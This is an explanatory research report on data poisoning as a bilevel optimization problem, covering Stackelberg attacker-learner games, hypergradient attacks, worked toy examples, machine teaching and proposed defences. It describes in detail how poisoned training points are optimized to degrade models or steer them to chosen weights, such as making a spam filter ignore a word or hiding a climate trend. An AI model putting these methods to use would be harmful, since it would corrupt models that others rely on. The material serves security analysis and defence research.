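# Data poisoning as a two-level optimization problem, and the methods for solving it

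## Poisoning as a problem within a problem

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine learning model through its training data. The attacker adds or alters some of the training examples so that training produces a flawed model, and never modifies the finished model directly. Attackers can do this through ordinary channels, because companies scrape text and images from the web, and spam filters learn from messages that anybody can send. Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, give the example of PDFRate, an online malware detector that let users confirm or dispute its verdicts on the files they submitted, so a malicious user could dispute correct verdicts.

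*Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey by Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), distinguishes three kinds of poisoning by the attacker's goal. Targeted attacks cause errors on a few chosen inputs, and backdoor attacks cause errors on any input carrying a planted trigger. In indiscriminate poisoning, the attacker wants the model to do badly in general, on data that nobody has tampered with.

Choosing effective poisoned data is a difficult optimization problem because the attacker can judge a set of poisoned points only by its effect on the trained model. Evaluating each candidate set therefore requires a training run, which is itself an optimization problem.

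### Training as the search for a low loss

The learner is the party that trains the model. Each training example consists of features x (for an email, perhaps the count of each word) and a label y (spam or not spam; in regression, a number). The model has adjustable parameters θ, and a loss function measures how far its prediction for one example is from the label. Gambella, Ghaddar and Naoum-Sawaya (2019), in *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning*, describe training as the search for the model with the lowest average loss on the training sample. The learner wants low loss on all the data the model might be given, but nobody knows that distribution, so the learner uses the sample instead, and poisoning exploits this substitution.

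The usual search method is gradient descent. The gradient of the loss is the list of its derivatives with respect to each parameter, and it points in the direction that increases the loss fastest. Gradient descent takes many small steps in the opposite direction. At a smooth minimum, the gradient is zero.

Learners often add a regularization term to the loss to reduce overfitting, where a model fits its sample too closely and tends to do worse on new data. The common ridge penalty is a constant λ times the sum of the squared parameters, and it pulls the parameters toward zero. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, found that stronger regularization can make poisoning more damaging, even though it limits how far any single point can move the model. This is because a heavily regularized model has less room to fit both the few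 poisoned points and the clean data.

Learners also hold out some clean examples, the validation set, to check a model on data it was not trained on. The attacker needs such a set too, to measure damage. Researchers then report the damage on a third set, the test set, because an attacker normally cannot control which inputs the model will receive later.

### The bilevel program

Write C for the clean training data, P for the poisoned points, V for the clean validation set, and L(D, θ) for the loss of the model with parameters θ, added up over a data set D. The attacker's problem is then:

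maximize L(V, θ̂) over all P in F

subject to θ̂ ∈ arg min over θ of [ L(C ∪ P, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖² ]

The first line is the outer problem, in which the attacker chooses P so that the trained model has a high loss on clean data. F is the feasible set, meaning the points the attacker may use, such as those with pixel values between 0 and 1 or those that a known filter will let through. The second line is the inner problem, in which the learner trains the model. "Arg min" means the parameters that minimize the expression in brackets, and training returns these as θ̂. An optimization problem with another one among its constraints is called a bilevel program. *Wild Patterns* (2017), an earlier survey, makes the same division, with the loss on untainted data in the outer problem and training on poisoned data in the inner one.

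The poisoned points P affect the attacker's objective only through the trained parameters θ̂. To improve a poisoned point by gradient, the attacker therefore needs the derivative of the clean loss with respect to that point, taken through training. The attacker can compute this derivative, called the hypergradient, either from the optimality conditions that hold when training ends or by differentiating through the training steps.

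The penalty appears only in the second line because, as Moreira Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026) explain in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, it is part of how the learner trains and has no bearing on whether the attack succeeded. They also show that for logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, the ridge penalty gives the inner problem exactly one solution, so each choice of P leads to one model. Without such a guarantee, the inner problem may have many solutions, which is why the formulation uses "∈" instead of an equals sign. Muñoz-González and colleagues conclude that, in practice, the attacker must evaluate the outer objective at the exact solution found for the inner problem.

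The loss also differs from what the attacker presumably wants, which is wrong answers. The number of errors jumps as the parameters move and is flat in between, so it has no useful gradient, and attackers maximize a smooth loss instead. The two can diverge. On Spambase, a collection of 4,601 emails, Moreira Costa and colleagues raised the number of poisoned points from 5% to 20% of the clean ones, and the clean training loss their attack reached rose from about 908 to 998. Test accuracy had already dropped by 26 percentage points at 5%, which was most of the total drop.

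Cinà and colleagues credit the gradient-based version of this attack to Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*. A support vector machine is a classifier that separates two classes with the widest margin it can. Before 2012, researchers had studied poisoning only for simple anomaly detectors. Biggio and colleagues took an image of a handwritten digit, gave it the wrong label, and moved its pixels step by step in the direction that raised the validation loss, recomputing the trained classifier after every step. The training set held 100 images of two digits, such as 7 and 1. Optimizing the mislabelled image raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. These figures come from single illustrative runs on a very small training set, and the results varied a good deal between random samples, but they showed that an optimized point can do far more harm than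 a random wrong label.

### A small example

A case with one parameter can be solved by hand. The model predicts w·x. There are four clean training points, all with x = 1 and y = 1, and the attacker adds one point with label −1 and a feature x of their choosing between −3 and 3. The loss is half the squared error, summed over the points, and the penalty is half of w². The learner minimizes

4 · ½(w − 1)² + ½(wx + 1)² + ½w²

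Setting the derivative to zero gives 4(w − 1) + x(wx + 1) + w = 0, and so

w = (4 − x)/(5 + x²)

This formula gives the solution to the inner problem for every possible attack. The attacker wants to maximize ½(w − 1)², the loss on a clean point.

| Poisoned feature x | Trained w | Clean loss ½(w − 1)² |
|---|---|---|
| no poisoned point | 0.800 | 0.020 |
| −3 | 0.500 | 0.125 |
| −1 | 0.833 | 0.014 |
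| 1 | 0.500 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.071 | 0.431 |

Even without poison, the penalty lowers w from 1 to 0.8. At x = −1 the "poisoned" point helps the learner, because a line of slope 1 predicts a label of −1 there. The best attack is x = 3, at the edge of the feasible set. With no limit on x, the best choice would be about 8.6, which pushes w slightly below zero and the clean loss to 0.56, so the answer depends partly on the feasible set.

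The same thing happens with real images. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) tests an earlier attack, Gradient Cancelling, requiring the poisoned images to have valid pixel values. The attack lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Its inventors had reported a larger drop without that restriction.

### What the attacker may change

An attacker can add points to the clean data or replace some of it. Lu, Kamath and Yu (*Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, 2022) consider adding more realistic, since changing existing records means breaking into the learner's database. Replacement makes more sense when the "attacker" owns the data and wants to stop others from training on it, because the owner can change all of it. Replacement also removes clean data. In the small example, using x = 3 to replace one of the four clean points, instead of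 adding it as a fifth, lowers w to exactly 0 and raises the clean loss from 0.431 to 0.5.

In classification, the attacker usually picks the label at the start and optimizes only the features, as Biggio and colleagues did. In regression, the label is a number, so the attacker can optimize it too. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018) introduced attacks that optimize features and label together, and reported a significant improvement from doing so. In *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (2026), the attacker keeps the features of real data points and shifts their labels within a total budget. In the small example, an attacker who can also set the label anywhere between −3 and 3 would choose −3 at x = 3. That gives w = −0.357 and a clean loss of 0.921, more than twice the damage done with the label fixed at −1.

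The label that an attack holds fixed can be wrong, as it was in the attack by Biggio and colleagues. They called this an important practical limit of their method, because a spammer can send any message but cannot decide how the recipients will mark it. Clean-label attacks avoid this problem by leaving the correct labels in place and changing the features only slightly, but they usually have to change many examples. Cinà and colleagues note that the indiscriminate clean-label attacks on neural networks in their survey altered a large share of the training set, which they think few real attackers could do.

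The size of an attack is usually given as a poison fraction, which researchers calculate in two ways. Koh and colleagues divide the number of poisoned points by the number of clean points, as do Lu and colleagues. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, divide by the total number of points, both clean and poisoned. One poisoned point among four clean ones is 25% on the first count and 20% on the second. The difference is small at the 3% common in experiments but matters at the top of the range, where a fraction of 1 on the first count means that half of the training set is poison. From here on, this report uses the first count unless otherwise stated.

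Neither count alone determines how hard an attack is, and a poison fraction is hard to interpret without the number of clean points. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), a benchmark of targeted and backdoor attacks, shows that results change with the size of the data set, even though papers state budgets as percentages. Lu and colleagues found the same for indiscriminate poisoning. When they held the fraction at 3% and enlarged the training set, two earlier attacks on handwritten digits grew weaker. One of these, by Muñoz-González and colleagues, had worked well on 1,000 training images. On the full data set, it lowered the accuracy of a logistic regression by 2.5 percentage points and that of a small convolutional network by 0.09.

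### What the attacker knows

Most of this research assumes that the attacker knows the clean training data, the type of model and the training procedure. Koh and colleagues assume the attacker also knows the test set. Real attackers rarely know this much, and Biggio and colleagues called knowledge of the training data generally unrealistic. An attacker without the training data can collect similar data, train a substitute model, and hope that poison made for the substitute also works on the original.

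Researchers assume a well-informed attacker because they want the worst case. If a model withstands an attacker who knows everything, the learner does not have to guess what a particular attacker knows. Koh and colleagues call this principle security by design. Moreira Costa and colleagues also define the feasible set with the worst case in mind. They let poisoned features take any value in a range, including values that could not occur in reality, so the best attack in their model is at least as harmful to the training loss as any realizable one.

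Muñoz-González and colleagues say that an attacker with perfect knowledge gives an upper bound on the damage. This holds when the bilevel program is solved exactly. An attack found by approximation gives only a lower bound on the possible damage, and if it fails, the model may be robust or the search may have been poor.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the data and the model but not which defense the learner uses. This attacker targets an undefended model while trying to keep the poisoned points inconspicuous.

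### Why an attack must be judged by retraining

The bilevel program defines damage in terms of the model produced by training on C ∪ P. Testing an attack by this definition means fixing the poisoned points, training a new model from scratch on the combined data with the learner's normal procedure, and evaluating it on clean test data. Few attackers have the compute to do this during the search, so many keep one model and train it for a few more steps whenever the poisoned points change.

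The score of that running model can be far from its value after further training. In the small example, w is 0.8 when the poisoned point is added at x = 3. Before any retraining, the clean loss is still 0.020, so the attack appears to have no effect. After one step of gradient descent with step size 0.1, w is −0.22 and the clean loss is 0.744. Further training brings w back to 0.071 and the loss to 0.431, so the loss after one step overstates the damage by more than 70%.

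Lu and colleagues recommend that the final training run match the original exactly. With fewer steps, the model would be undertrained, and the resulting errors would be wrongly attributed to the attack. They also tried leaving the learner's response out of the search. Poisoned points generated against a frozen logistic regression lowered its accuracy by 0.05 percentage points after retraining, compared with 2.79 for those generated against a model that took 20 training steps for each attacker step.

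At least one method that had looked good under easier conditions failed when models were retrained from scratch. *MetaPoison* (2020), which concerns targeted attacks but faces the same problem, used six newly trained models, each with a different random seed, for each of ten target images. Feature collision, an older technique that relies on the network's internal representation of the images not changing, failed in every trial at every budget.

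The learner that the attacker optimizes the poison against may also differ from the one that people use. The attack in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* replaced 1,000 of 40,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and trained a new model from random initial parameters at every step of the search. Test accuracy fell from 92% to 78%. To make the hypergradient usable, however, the researchers had altered the network so that its training responded more smoothly to changes in the data. When they put the same poisoned images into the training set of a standard network, accuracy fell by about 10 points instead of 14, from 92.8% to 82.6%.

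## Attacker and learner as leader and follower

Economists have studied problems with this structure since 1934, when Heinrich von Stackelberg described markets in which one firm moves before another. In a Stackelberg game, the leader commits to a move, and the follower observes it and makes its best reply. The leader anticipates the reply to each possible move and chooses the move that leads to the best outcome for itself. Lu and colleagues treat poisoning as such a game, in which the attacker leads by choosing the poisoned points P and the learner follows by training on C ∪ P. The best P, together with the model that training on it produces, is a Stackelberg equilibrium.

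Only the attacker has to anticipate the other player's response. The learner can train as usual, without knowing that an attacker exists, because ordinary training minimizes the learner's own loss and is therefore the follower's best reply.

### Why the order of play matters

If both players moved at once, the usual solution would be a Nash equilibrium, a pair of moves in which neither player could gain by changing only their own. *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2012) models spam filtering this way. The concept doesn't help with poisoning. In the small example, the attacker's payoff is the clean loss ½(w − 1)², which does not contain the poisoned feature x. With w held fixed, every x gives the attacker the same payoff, so any x, paired with the w that training on it produces, is a Nash equilibrium. This includes x = −1, where the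 poisoned feature improves the model.

The derivatives show the same thing. With w fixed, the derivative of the clean loss with respect to x is zero. The hypergradient takes the learner's response, dw/dx, into account:

d(clean loss)/dx = (w − 1) · dw/dx

At x = 1, the trained w is 0.5 and dw/dx is −1/3. The derivative of the clean loss with respect to x is therefore 1/6, so moving the point outward raises that loss. Lu and colleagues built their attack, total gradient descent ascent, around the hypergradient.

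Poisoning also differs from a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The attacker scores the model on clean data, while the learner fits clean and poisoned data together, so both can gain at once. If the small example puts no limit on x, moving the poisoned point from 4 to 8.6 lowers the learner's training loss, including the penalty, from 2.50 to 2.37 and raises the clean loss from 0.50 to 0.56. A zero-sum attacker, who wants the training loss as high as possible, would stop at 4.

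Min-max attacks use the zero-sum version because it is easier to solve, but it counts loss on the poisoned points as a gain for the attacker. On handwritten digits, with a poison fraction of 3%, Lu and colleagues' attack lowered the accuracy of a logistic regression by 2.79 percentage points, a fully connected network by 1.50 and a convolutional network by 1.11. The zero-sum version lowered the logistic regression's accuracy by 0.02 points and slightly raised that of the two networks. Some of this gap may come from the algorithm, since an older zero-sum attack lowered the logistic regression's accuracy by 2.55 points in the same paper's tests.

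They also reversed the order so that the learner led, and the three drops shrank to 2.56, 1.06 and 0.47 points. The learner cannot have finished training before the poison arrived, because the poison would then have had no effect. If they retrained the models on the finished poison, as in their other experiments, the learner still moved last, and the reversal weakened only the attacker's search.

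### Games in which the learner leads

In an earlier line of work, the learner moves first. In *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011), the learner commits to a spam filter, which email senders can then probe. The senders rewrite their messages to get past it, with a penalty that grows with the size of the changes. They alter the messages that the finished filter judges, so this is not poisoning, but it is still a bilevel program, with the learner's problem on the outside and the adversary's on the inside.

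Brückner and Scheffer trained filters on 400 messages at a time from the oldest part of four email collections and tested them on later mail. Their best Stackelberg filter did statistically significantly better than an ordinary support vector machine in 69 comparisons and significantly worse in 6. Against a filter based on simultaneous play, it did significantly better in 16 and significantly worse in 14, so the assumed order of play mattered little in these tests. Most methods did about equally well on a collection that covered only three months, during which the senders had probably changed little.

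They did not let the adversary lead because, they argued, an adversary who reveals the changed data first leaves the learner with a simple optimization problem. That is a good objection when the learner will be tested on the same changed data. In poisoning, however, the learner trains on a mixture of clean and changed data and is tested on clean data. Solving the training problem well then carries the damage into the model.

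*Strategic Classification* (2015), a successor to their game, defines the equilibrium over the underlying distribution of data instead of a sample. In another successor, *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality*, Wei, Xu and colleagues (2026) solve the version with squared losses exactly, although the general problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time. With squared losses, the follower's best reply has a formula. Substituting it and changing variables turns the game into a least-squares problem on the surface of a sphere.

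### When several models fit equally well

A Stackelberg game is incomplete if the follower has several best replies. In poisoning this happens when different models reach the same lowest training loss. The attacker cannot tell which of them training will return, and they may do very differently on clean data. Write S(P) for the set of these models. There are two standard ways to complete the game:

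optimistic: choose P to maximize the highest L(V, θ) among all θ in S(P)

pessimistic: choose P to maximize the lowest L(V, θ) among all θ in S(P)

Game theorists also call these the strong and weak conventions, as *Distributed Containment of a Compromised Agent through Repulsive Cages* (2026) does. The names reflect the leader's point of view, which is confusing here because the attacker's optimistic case is the learner's worst case. The optimistic version gives the upper bound on damage needed for a security analysis, while the pessimistic version gives the damage an attacker can guarantee. Brückner and Scheffer made the learner the leader and chose the pessimistic convention, so their learner prepares for the most harmful of the senders' best replies.

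To see how far apart the two can be, give the small example a second feature, such as the frequency of a word that occurs in none of the training emails, and remove the penalty. The model is now w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The clean points have x₁ = 1 and label 1, the poisoned point has x₁ = 3 and label −1, and x₂ is 0 in all of them. Training sets w₁ to 1/13, or 0.077. It does not determine w₂, which has no effect on any prediction for the training data. Now let a clean validation email contain the word, with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 and label 1. Its loss is ½(w₁ + w₂ − 1)², which has no definite value until something fixes w₂. If w₂ may lie anywhere between −1 and 1, the results are:

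| How the tie is broken | w₂ | Clean loss |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic: best for the attacker | −1 | 1.849 |
| Pessimistic: worst for the attacker | 0.923 | 0 |
| Gradient descent from zero, or a tiny ridge penalty | 0 | 0.426 |

The same poisoned point can do great harm or none, depending on the convention. Under the pessimistic convention, no x₁ between −3 and 3 does any harm, because some permitted w₂ always corrects the prediction.

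The attacker can also put a small amount of the word into the poisoned email, so that x₂ = s for some small s > 0. No clean training point contains the word, so training pushes w₂ to −1 to fit the poisoned label, and the tie disappears. The clean loss is 1.805 at s = 0.1 and 1.845 at s = 0.01, and it approaches 1.849 as s shrinks. At s = 0 the tie returns and the pessimistic payoff drops to zero. The pessimistic attacker therefore has no best s, since a smaller positive s is always better. The optimistic attacker picks s = 0.

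Stein and Zemkoho (2026) write in *A true single-level reformulation for pessimistic bilevel optimization* that it is very easy to find problems like this, where the optimistic version has a solution and the pessimistic one does not. *A Review of Bilevel Optimization* (2025) calls the pessimistic version in effect a three-level problem, because solving it also requires searching S(P) for the leader's worst outcome. Stein and Zemkoho, however, rewrite it as an ordinary single-level problem, and their early experiments suggest that it need not be harder than the optimistic one. Their duality argument suits problems where the leader minimizes a function that is concave in the follower's variables. An attacker minimizes the negative of the clean loss, which is concave for a linear model with a convex loss, so poisoning such models looks like a natural candidate for their method.

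In *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (November 2026), Mattia Solla and Johannes Royset take the optimistic view and allow inner problems with ties. Their method adds a small multiple of the squared parameters to the learner's loss, smooths its kinks, and then shrinks both changes toward zero. In the example above, the added term would select w₂ = 0 and a clean loss of 0.426, which is not the optimistic answer. Their convergence guarantees avoid this conflict by requiring the inner solution to be locally unique or, for a weaker guarantee, all tied solutions to give the leader the same value. In both cases, the optimistic and pessimistic versions agree.

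One of their tests is a regression-poisoning attack on synthetic data with 100 training points and 50 features. The attacker could shift the labels by about 3% of their overall magnitude. Averaged over five data sets, the attack raised the validation error from 8.48 to between 16.0 and 17.0, depending on the variant of the algorithm. The best of 2,000 random shifts raised it to 11.3. On separate test data, the error was 12.7 to 13.4 with the attack and 10.7 with random search, so optimization helped the attacker there too. However, the learner used a ridge penalty, which gives every attack exactly one trained model, so the experiment provides no evidence on how to handle ties.

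Ties are normal for large neural networks. An overparameterized network has more parameters than training points, and typically infinitely many settings of them reach the lowest training loss. *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization* (Vicol, Lorraine and colleagues, 2022) shows that neither convention describes what the usual algorithms find. The solution they reach depends on where training starts and how it proceeds, as in the example, where gradient descent leaves w₂ at its starting value. A "cold start", which restarts training from the same initial parameters after every change to the data, can lead to a different model from a "warm start", which continues from the current parameters.

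Lu and colleagues compared two such schemes on handwritten digits. Poison made by restarting from the clean model at every step lowered the fully connected network's accuracy by 1.27 points, compared with 1.50 under the other scheme. For the convolutional network, the drops were 0.80 and 1.11 points. This is weak evidence about ties, because restarting also leaves the model less time to adjust to the poison.

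For such networks, P alone does not determine the attacker's payoff. A practical solution is to define the follower as the whole training procedure, including its starting point and random seed, so that each P again leads to one model. An attacker who does not know the seed has to aim for a high average loss over many seeds, and a fair test of the attack has to average over them too.

### Objections to the game

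In this game, the learner responds only by training. Ou and Samavi (2019), in *Mixed Strategy Game Model Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, object that a learner would also filter the data and that attackers would adapt. In their game, the learner discards every point beyond some distance from the center of the data, and the attacker chooses how far out to put the poison. Poison does more harm the farther out it is, so an attacker who knows the filter puts the points just inside its edge. The learner then does best to tighten the filter slightly, and the attacker moves inward again. Ou and Samavi prove that, except in rare cases, no fixed pair of choices is stable, so the learner should choose the filter at random. They tested this on the Spambase emails with an attacker who controlled a fifth of the training data. A learner who removed either 5.8% or 15.7% of the points, with roughly equal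 probability, had an accuracy of 85.6%, and adding a third option raised it to 86.1%.

The leader-follower model still applies when the learner uses a known, fixed filter, because the feasible set already accounts for it. If the filter is random, the attacker has to maximize an expected loss instead. Some learners have good reason not to filter. *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (2026) adds costs for both sides to a game where many vehicles train a shared model. Its conditions imply that if defending costs more than the damage it would prevent, and the attacker still gains from attacking, then attacking an undefended learner is a stable outcome.

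Another objection is that the attacker must know the training rule to predict the learner's response. Every Stackelberg game requires the leader to have such knowledge about the follower, and some require more than this one. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) points out that the learner, who leads in Brückner and Scheffer's game, needs perfect information about the adversary's costs and possible actions. A training loss is usually easier to guess than a spammer's motives. Simultaneous play requires even more knowledge, because Brückner and colleagues assume that both players know both cost functions. A wrong guess about the training rule can still weaken the attack. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, poison made against a convolutional network worked on all the models they tried, but poison made against the logistic regression or the fully connected network did much less harm to other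 models.

Finally, the game is played once, while many learners retrain as new data come in. Brückner and colleagues recommend a repeated game for a learner who can add the adversary's past moves to the training data and retrain. The single game still fits a model trained once on a fixed dataset, and it gives the damage at one training run, but it can overstate the lasting damage. Suppose the learner in the original small example collects four more clean points and retrains with the poisoned point at x = 3 still in the data. Then w rises from 0.071 to 0.278, and the loss on each clean point falls from 0.431 to 0.261. An attacker who cares about that later model should optimize against the data the learner will have by then, or keep adding poison.

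## Machine teaching: finding the data that produce a given model

An attacker may already have a particular bad model in mind and need only the training data that produce it. Researchers in machine teaching study the same task, usually for benign purposes. Given a learning algorithm and a desired model, they look for the best training set that yields that model. Zhu (2015), in *Machine Teaching*, calls this the inverse of machine learning. Let A(D) be the model that algorithm A produces from data D. The teacher starts with a target model θ* and searches for a data set D, often the smallest, such that A(D) = θ*.

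Machine teaching is useful when the teacher knows the target model but cannot give it to the learner. Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, give the example of a geologist who can classify rocks but cannot copy that skill into a student's mind, and so has to pick good samples to show. Similarly, a spammer may know how they want a filter to behave but have to change it through its training data.

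Choosing the examples can greatly reduce the number a learner needs. Suppose a learner has to locate a threshold between 0 and 1 to within 0.001. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this takes about 1,000 random labelled examples, or about 10 if the learner can choose which points to have labelled, halving the interval each time. A teacher who knows the threshold needs two examples, one just below it and one just above.

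### Teaching dimension

A model's teaching dimension is the size of the smallest training set that teaches it. In *On the Complexity of Teaching*, Goldman and Kearns (1992) defined the term for learners that may return any model in a known class that agrees with all the examples. The training set must therefore rule out every model in the class except the target.

Liu and Zhu (2015), in *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners*, illustrate this with classifiers that label the whole numbers from 1 to 10 as negative below a threshold and positive from the threshold up. The number 8 labeled negative and the number 9 labeled positive are enough to teach a threshold of 9. If the threshold can be any real number, no finite training set is enough, because a gap always remains between the nearest negative and positive examples. But two examples are enough for a support vector machine, because it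 always puts the boundary midway between them. Liu and Zhu therefore made the teaching dimension depend on the algorithm as well as the target, and worked it out for three linear learners.

Ridge regression, which minimizes squared error plus a ridge penalty, is the simplest case. Suppose the penalty λ is 1 and the teacher wants w = 2, using one point at x = 1 with label y. The learner minimizes

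½(w − y)² + ½w²

which gives w = y/2, so the label must be 4. A line of slope 2 passes through the point (1, 2), but a label of 2 would teach w = 1, because the penalty shrinks the estimate. For a target w* and any nonzero x, the right label is w*x + λw*/x. One point is enough however many features there are, since the teacher can make the label as large as necessary.

In classification, the label can only be −1 or 1, which limits how far one point can move the model. A point has no effect on a support vector machine once y·w·x exceeds 1. A positive point can therefore help hold w at 2 only if x is at most 0.5, so it contributes at most 0.5 to the derivative of the training loss. The penalty contributes λw = 2 in the other direction, so the teacher needs four points. The same reasoning gives 15 points for logistic regression.

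| Learner, without an intercept | Points needed to teach w* exactly | For w* = 2 and λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 1 | 1 |
| Support vector machine | λ‖w*‖², rounded up | 4 |
| Logistic regression | λ‖w*‖²/0.2785, rounded up | 15 |

If the teacher cares only about which inputs the classifier labels positive, any positive multiple of w* works, and one point is enough for either classifier.

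### From teacher to attacker

Zhu's *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family* (2013) had already posed teaching as a balance between the learner's future loss and the teacher's effort, for one family of statistical models. Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, extended the idea to learners that train by optimization, and put an attacker in the teacher's place. The attacker's problem is:

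minimize R(θ̂) + E(D, D₀) over all D in F

subject to θ̂ ∈ arg min over θ of the learner's training loss on D

D₀ is the original training set and D is the altered one. The risk R is low when the trained model suits the attacker, for instance when its parameters are close to θ*. The effort E measures how much D differs from D₀, and the attacker keeps it low to avoid detection.

A teacher solves the same problem with a benign target, and usually starts with no data. The effort term might measure the number of examples or the mental load on a student. Indiscriminate poisoning also fits this formulation if R is minus the clean loss and a limit on the number of poisoned points replaces the effort term. The general definition by Zhu and colleagues allows both changes, so the attacker does not need a target model.

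The starting data matter most when an attacker can only add points, because the poison must then counteract the effect of the clean data. In the earlier example with four clean points and a penalty of 1, a single added point at x = 1 needs a label of 8 to bring w to 2, whereas a label of 4 would be enough without the clean data. With 100 clean points, the label would have to be 104. If labels cannot exceed 3, the attacker needs six added points at x = 1 to bring w to 2 in the four-point example.

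The size of the attack needed also depends on the target. In the same example, w = 0 has the same clean loss as w = 2, but a single point at x = 1 reaches it with a label of −4, because the penalty now pulls w toward the target.

### Three attacks that edit the data

Mei and Zhu let the attacker edit the original data, so in their experiments the poison does not have to counteract clean points. They consider only convex learners and continuous changes to the data, which excludes flipping class labels. Their general method replaces the training problem with its KKT conditions and improves the data step by step, using a gradient computed by implicit differentiation.

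Mei and Zhu first attacked a support vector machine that sorted 1,600 wines into better and worse from 11 measurements. The fictitious attacker wanted alcohol to look like the only feature related to quality. Mei and Zhu relabelled the wines by whether their alcohol content was above average, trained a second support vector machine on those labels, and used its weights as the target. The attacker could change any measurement of any wine, but not the original quality labels. They defined the attacker's effort as proportional to the sum of the squared changes.

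The optimized attack reached the target weights with an effort of 370. A simpler attack, which moved each wine to the nearest point that the target model classified with no loss, needed 515. The optimized attack mostly changed the alcohol values, raising them sharply in the good wines.

The logistic regression attack used the Spambase emails, with 57 features such as the frequency of particular words. The attacker wanted the filter to ignore the word "credit", which is a useful sign of spam. Mei and Zhu made the target model by setting the frequency of "credit" to zero in every email and retraining. Using those edited emails as the attack would have required an effort of 390, while the optimized attack required 232. It lowered the frequency of the word in spam and raised it in legitimate email until the word no longer helped distinguish the two.

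Neither comparison attack optimized the data, so reductions of 28% and 41% are weak evidence for the method. Mei and Zhu prove that the attack problem is convex for the support vector machine, so gradient descent cannot get stuck at a poor solution, but they give no such proof for logistic regression. They measured success by distance to the target weights and did not report the poisoned models' accuracy, so the experiments show that the attack can move a model toward chosen weights, but not how much this harms its accuracy.

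The third attack targeted ordinary linear regression without a penalty, and its solution has an exact formula. The data were the number of frozen days on Lake Mendota, in Wisconsin, for each year from 1900 to 2000. The fitted line falls by 0.1 days per year, which indicates warming. The attacker wanted to hide this trend by changing the day counts until the slope was no longer negative.

The best attack depends on how the attacker measures effort. If effort is the sum of the squared changes, the best attack spreads the changes across the whole record. For a slope of exactly −0.1, it subtracts 5 days from the count for 1900, adds 5 to the count for 2000, and changes the years between in proportion to their distance from 1950. These changes total 255 days. If effort is the sum of the absolute changes, the best attack changes only the last year, by about 172 days. The total is smaller, but a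 single winter gains more than five months of ice.

### The defences they suggest

Mei and Zhu leave defences to future work, but they propose one candidate and argue against another, robust learning. Robust learning methods prepare a model for corrupted test data and assume that the training data are clean. A training-set attack violates that assumption, so a robust learner would guard against further corruption of data that are already corrupted. Mei and Zhu expect this to produce a very poor model.

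They propose working out the optimal attack in advance and having human analysts inspect the data it would change. The analysts might look at extreme years in a climate record, legitimate emails that mention "credit" unusually often, or good wines with very high alcohol values. This would probably catch the attack that changes one year by 172 days. It would be much less effective against the tilt, which changes no year by more than 5 days, so the defender has to guess how the attacker measures effort.

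### Does the teacher have to know the learner exactly?

Mei and Zhu assume that the attacker has full knowledge of the learning algorithm, which they call a strong assumption that serves as a starting point. The assumption matters in the ridge example because a label of 4 produces w = 2 only if the penalty is 1. A penalty of 0.5 gives w = 2.67, and a penalty of 1.5 gives w = 1.6.

Zhu, Liu and Lopes (2017), in *No Learner Left Behind*, point out that no finite training set can teach exactly the same nonzero weight to two ridge learners with different penalties. A teacher who accepts a small error can still succeed by using more data. Suppose the penalty lies between 0.5 and 1.5, and features lie between −1 and 1. By their formula, nine points are enough to bring the learned weight w within 0.1 of a target of 2 for any penalty in that range. One such training set has all nine points at x =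 1, each with a label of about 2.22. The penalty matters less as the amount of data grows, and getting within 0.01 takes 99 points.

When an attacker adds points, the clean data also reduce the effect of misjudging the penalty. With four clean points and one added point with a label of 8, the trained w is 2.18 at a penalty of 0.5 and 1.85 at 1.5. Both values are closer to the target of 2 than those from the teacher's single point. An attacker who misjudges the penalty may miss the target by less than a teacher would, but has to know the clean data.

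Some mistakes about the learner are more serious than others. In *Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge*, Devidze, Mansouri and colleagues (2020) studied a learner who starts with some degree of belief in each possible model and lowers it whenever an example contradicts that model. If the teacher misjudges each initial belief by up to 20%, their bound keeps the learner's final error within 1.5 times what the teacher intended. If the teacher misjudges how fast the beliefs fall, there are cases where the learner ends up no better than guessing. In their tests this happened mainly because the teacher misjudged when to stop, which checking the learner's progress could prevent. They call full knowledge of the learner clearly unrealistic for teaching people, but potentially meaningful for studying how vulnerable a machine learning system is.

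A teacher may not know which features the learner uses. Dasgupta, Hsu and colleagues (2019), in *Teaching a black-box learner*, construct a case with k features in which the learner sets a threshold on only one of them. Two examples are enough if the teacher knows which feature it is, but a teacher who doesn't know and can't see how the learner is doing has to provide all 2k examples. Testing the learner's current model between examples helps a great deal. In general, the teacher then needs at most the smallest possible number of examples multiplied by two logarithmic factors, one for the number of possible examples and one for the number of possible models. An attacker could try this against a service like PDFRate, the malware detector that users could correct.

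Zhu argues that the model of the learner only needs to be "good enough", and cites an experiment in which people learned to sort items into two categories. Those who studied examples optimized for a simple model of human memory scored 72.5% on a test, compared with 69.8% for those who studied random examples, a small but statistically significant gain.

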